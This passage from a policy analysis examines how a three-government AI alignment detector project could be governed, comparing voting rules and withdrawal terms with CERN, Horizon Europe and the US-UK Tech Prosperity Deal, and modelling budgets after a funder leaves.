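C gains little from a minimum contribution if the project collapses when one government changes its mind. The rules on voting, management and withdrawal affect how much a joint project produces and whether it survives a quarrel between its funders.

### What counts as productive

| Measure | In the example project | Where evaluators have measured it |
|---|---|---|
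| Output | Papers, code and detectors per million spent | Grants and prizes at the BSF |
| Use | Developers and ministries that run the detector, or repair a model because of it | Sales and royalties at BIRD |
| Speed | Months from signing to a detector that works on a frontier model | Audits of ITER's schedule |
| Survival | Share of the planned work still running a year after a funder leaves | Studies of international organisations, which mostly record whether the body still exists |

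These goals can conflict. A team that has to produce many papers may neglect the work of making its code usable. A treaty may help a project survive but delay its start.

Suppose a contract takes six months to negotiate and gives the project a 60% chance of surviving a change of government. A treaty takes two and a half years and gives it a 90% chance. The research takes two years either way, and the method stays useful until T years from now. The expected years of use are

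contract: 0.6 × (T − 2.5)

treaty: 0.9 × (T − 4.5)

If T is five, the contract gives 1.5 years of use and the treaty 0.45. The treaty gives more use only if T is more than 8.5. The probabilities are invented, but a treaty would have to improve survival a great deal to justify a two-year delay for a detector.

Survival is also the easiest measure to misread. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) found that of 561 intergovernmental bodies founded since 1815, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist. But 101 of those had merged with another body or had a successor. Europe's two early space organisations, for instance, merged to form the European Space Agency. Other bodies still exist in name but do very little, and the political scientist Julia Gray calls these "zombies". Funders of alignment research should give most weight to whether their results are used, because a detector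 offers no protection unless someone runs it.

### Votes by state or by money

A, B and C could have one vote each, as CERN's members do, or weight votes by their contributions of 60, 30 and 10 million. Weighted votes are less fair than they look, because A could decide anything that needs only a simple majority, even if B and C both objected.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
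| One vote each, unanimity | All three together | Each government can block |
| One vote each, two out of three | Any two | B and C can outvote A |
| Votes by money, more than half | A alone | B and C have no influence |
| Votes by money, two-thirds | A with either partner | A can block, and B has no more influence than C |
| Votes by money, three-quarters | A with B | C has no influence |

If each government independently supports 80% of proposals, 51% will pass under unanimity and 90% will pass if two votes out of three are enough. Unanimity is therefore a poor rule for routine decisions. For the budget, the best rule is probably to require support from governments that contribute two-thirds of the money, because neither A alone nor its two partners together can then pass a budget. The governments could keep unanimity for admitting a new member or changing the project's purpose.

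There is little evidence that voting rules decide whether a body lasts. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied 150 international organisations in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. They expected flexible organisations, including those that decide by majority or have amendment and withdrawal clauses, to last longer, but found no support for this. The study measures the survival of organisations of every kind, so majority voting could still make research faster.

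### Management, selection and disputes

The project needs staff to run it between votes. In Debre and Dijkstra's study, secretariat size was the only design feature that predicted survival, and organisations with more staff were more likely to survive. But governments also give more staff to the organisations they value most, so this correlation alone is not a reason for A, B and C to hire more officials.

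A study of American research projects is closer to the example. In 2007 Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler surveyed 491 collaborations funded by the National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate their work, which explained why they reported fewer results. All the projects were in one country, so coordination is probably harder for allied governments. A small office with power to move money between teams seems worth its cost, especially since ITER's reviewers found that no one was clearly responsible for key decisions there. The governments' committee could meet quarterly and approve only the annual budget and very large changes.

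Ministers should set the subject and the budget but let scientists choose the proposals. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that those with better review scores produced more papers and patents. Later researchers found that the scores were much worse at distinguishing between very good proposals. This is evidence that expert panels can recognise weak proposals, though it does not compare panels with ministers. There seems to be no similar study of international funds.

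Barbara Koremenos reported in 2007 that only about half of a random sample of international agreements included a way to settle disputes. CERN's Convention (*Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*) sends disputes between members to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on something else. A case there usually takes years, and the example project lasts two years. An arbitrator who must decide within 30 days would be more useful, at least for disputes about money.

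### What usually happens when a member leaves

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied departures from 532 organisations since 1909. On average, a departure did not make an organisation more likely to die, but the departure of a founding member did. Organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, apparently because the remaining members reformed the organisation or the powerful state came back.

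A is both a founder and the most powerful member, so these findings have opposite implications for it. The study also counts an organisation as dead once it has fewer than three members, so the example project would count as dead if any government left, even if the other two finished the detector. The cases below better show how a departure affects research.

### Spain leaves CERN and returns

When Spain joined CERN in the early 1960s, it was due to pay about 3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4% of the budget. It soon asked for reductions, and CERN cut Spain's contribution by 50% in 1964, 35% in 1965 and 20% in 1966, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. In 1968 Spain asked to pay half for five years and gave notice that it would otherwise leave.

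Spain said it could not afford its share of CERN's budget, which was rising to pay for a new accelerator (Physics Today, *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN*, 1982). *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023) adds that Spain had offered to host the accelerator and CERN had left its site off the shortlist. Aguilar-Benitez, a physicist who was training in Spain at the time, thinks this was probably a pretext.

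The CERN Convention lets a member leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. If the same wording applied in 1968, when Spain gave notice, Spain should have stayed until the end of 1969. It asked CERN to put the notice on hold, then wrote in June 1969 that it had left in December 1968.

Leaving CERN saved Spain a few million francs a year, but the country lost most of its experimental particle physicists. The three people leading the work at its nuclear research centre left, and some doctoral students at CERN never came back. A handful of physicists stayed to analyse CERN's data, and informal help from a group there kept the field going in Spain. In 1973 CERN approved an experiment that the Spanish team had proposed.

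Spain rejoined CERN in 1983, after 15 years away. CERN let it pay between 30% and 83% of its normal contribution during a six-year transition. CERN's *Spain rejoins* describes the return as a "renaissance" for particle physics in the country. But Spain fell behind on its payments in the early 1990s and again around 2011, and by November 2012 it owed 137 million francs. Aguilar-Benitez concludes that Spain "is not the most reliable partner".

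### CERN ends cooperation with Russia

Russia took part in CERN without ever being a member, under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' written notice (CERN (2023)). CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine but let the agreement run until it expired on November 30, 2024.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, and about 500 were still affected as the laboratory prepared to cut ties with Russia, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). CERN had meanwhile moved their tasks and know-how to other institutes. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 people found new employers in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral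 students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

CERN and its partners had to find 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments, plus 50 million over time, about 4% of one year's budget, for equipment that Russia had promised. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought the handover had succeeded in most cases but accepted that "there may be exceptions where science will suffer".

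CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow. Existing joint projects continue, but the partners can't start new ones. Critics want CERN to end this agreement too, because Russia provides nearly 80% of the institute's budget. Supporters see it as a way to keep communication open. The gradual exit worked partly because Russia supplied people and parts, and no one had to stop the accelerator when it left. A gradual exit by A may be harder because A supplies the model.

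### Britain outside Horizon Europe

Britain's December 2020 trade agreement with the EU provided for Britain to join Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The two sides still had to adopt a protocol, and the agreement set no deadline for doing so. The European Commission held the protocol back during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, and Britain stayed outside the programme for three years.

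Researchers in Britain could finish projects they had won under the previous programme, because the withdrawal agreement protected those grants. They could also apply to the new programme, but the EU could not pay the winners. Holders of European Research Council grants had to move to an eligible country or give up the grant. The British government paid more than £1 billion to successful applicants who stayed. This funding kept individual projects going, but British institutions generally could not lead a consortium, and some partners abroad became reluctant to include them.

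Britain rejoined in January 2024, after settling the Northern Ireland dispute. It did not have to pay for the years it missed, and it receives compensation if its researchers win much less than it pays in. In November 2026, Britain and the EU reviewed the trade agreement and affirmed that it "functions effectively", apart from certain barriers (Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026)).

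### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed this memorandum on September 18, 2025. In it, they planned joint research programmes between their science agencies and closer work between UK AISI and US CAISI, including staff exchanges. They also planned to cooperate on nuclear energy and quantum technology.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* creates no legal obligations and commits no money. It becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. Either side can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they can't agree on a date.

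In December 2025, less than three months after the signing, officials confirmed that the United States had suspended its technology agreement with Britain (Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025)). US officials were unhappy with British digital regulation and food standards, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited the trade condition and said work would resume after "substantial progress" (News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*). Because the condition let the United States stop immediately, the 180-day notice period did not protect Britain.

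Talks restarted in February 2026, but the revival is only partial, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The two sides still disagree over online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax. In August, after President Trump threatened a 100% tariff, Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

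The harm done by the suspension is hard to estimate. No grants stopped, because the deal had not funded any. Companies have abandoned some of the £31 billion of investment they announced alongside it, though not necessarily because of the suspension. In June 2026 the British business secretary, Peter Kyle, credited the deal with £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity (Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). That figure is almost ten times what the companies had announced, and it doesn't measure research.

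Some cooperation continued under other arrangements. The memorandum had left the earlier agreement between UK AISI and US CAISI untouched, and the two bodies assessed a Chinese model together. In September 2026 the two defence ministries announced a new partnership on AI and autonomy (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). Separate agreements are untidy, but they make it harder for one dispute to stop all cooperation.

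Britain's absence from Horizon Europe and the suspension of this deal both resulted from a government using research cooperation to pressure a partner in an unrelated dispute. In each case, the text of the agreement made this easy. A, B and C should fix a starting date and make the project independent of any other agreement. A could still leave, but it would have to do so openly and serve its notice.

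### Do small endowed funds outlast large negotiated bodies?

The three American and Israeli funds have lasted about 50 years on their endowments, while the French and German fighter programme collapsed after nine. But a joint body doesn't have to be small or endowed to last. CERN is older than all three funds and depends on its members' yearly contributions.

The statistics also contradict the claim about size. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that bodies with large and varied memberships survive better, as do technical and scientific bodies. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that governments dissolve major organisations at a much lower rate than minor ones. These studies exclude bodies with only two member states, so they can't show how bilateral funds compare.

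Missing records make the comparison even less reliable. Suppose governments set up 20 small funds and 10 treaty bodies, and half of each survive for 50 years. All the treaty bodies appear in public registers, but only two of the ten failed funds left any records. A historian would find that 10 out of 12 funds had survived (83%), compared with 5 out of 10 treaty bodies (50%), although the true rates were the same. A fair test would start from a list of every fund that governments announced in, say, the 1970s and find out what happened to each one.

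An endowment probably helps a small fund survive, because nobody has to vote for its money every year. Spain's repeated requests for reductions show how yearly contributions invite bargaining. But the claim as a whole is unproven, and the part about large bodies looks wrong. A two-year project can get much of this protection if its funders pay in advance.

### Withdrawal terms for the example project

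1. The project starts on a fixed date and does not depend on any other agreement.
2. Each government pays six months in advance, into an account that the project office controls.
3. A government may leave after six months' written notice. It also pays its share of any grants that the project awarded before the notice.
4. Every government keeps its licence to whatever the project produced before the departure. One that leaves has no right to later versions.
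5. Researchers from the departing country may finish work in progress and keep access to unclassified data for 12 months. Each government takes back its classified material.
6. The company's contract is with the project's host institution and continues if A leaves. The project may move any planned trial on the model into the notice period.
7. An arbitrator settles disputes about money within 30 days.
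8. A government that returns pays only from the date of its return.

These terms could make leaving too easy. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research suggesting that generous treatment of one departing state can encourage others to follow. But harsher terms might stop A from joining, and taking back a licence would leave A's ministries with less protection against a faulty model. Losing later versions is a reasonable penalty, because a detector needs refitting whenever the model changes. The project should still warn the company about dangerous weaknesses after A leaves, since the company's customers did not choose to withdraw.

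### A leaves in year two

Suppose the project spends 50 million a year. On the first day of month 13, A pays its instalment of 15 million for the next six months. The following day, A's new government gives notice. A had promised 60 million in total, but the project has already spent 30 million of that, so at most 30 million is at risk.

B and C will pay 20 million in year two. The project has also awarded grants worth 20 million for months 19 to 24, and A's share of those is 12 million.

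| What A pays in year two | Amount from A | Total for year two |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, if the agreement had no notice period or advance payment | 0 | 20 million |
| The instalment it has already paid | 15 million | 35 million |
| The instalment and its share of existing grants | 27 million | 47 million |
| Everything it originally promised | 30 million | 50 million |

The office can count on only 15 million from A. A may refuse to pay the other 12 million whatever the arbitrator decides, and Spain's debts to CERN show how long a government can take to pay. The office should therefore plan for a 35 million budget. If it slows spending at once, it has to cut the year's work by 30%. If it keeps spending at the current rate until A leaves, it will have 10 million for the last six months instead of 25 million, a cut of 60%. The grant terms should let the office reduce later payments if a funder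 leaves, even though this makes the grants less attractive to researchers.

Losing the model is worse, because the team planned to use it for trials in months 8 and 20, and A's notice expires at the end of month 18. Under the sixth term, the team can bring the second trial forward to month 17. The detector will be three months less developed, but B's staff can still run their secret test on the company's real model.

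This only works if A lets the company cooperate during the notice period. Under an export order like the one in June 2026, the team would be left with only its results from month 8 and whatever it had built on open-weight models. The team should therefore run a small version of the secret test in the first trial, even if the detector is still crude.

After month 18, B and C can continue with open-weight models and keep improving the training code. A has only the version of the code from the day it left. Its ministries will eventually need either a new detector of their own or the one B and C have kept up to date, which gives A a practical reason to return.
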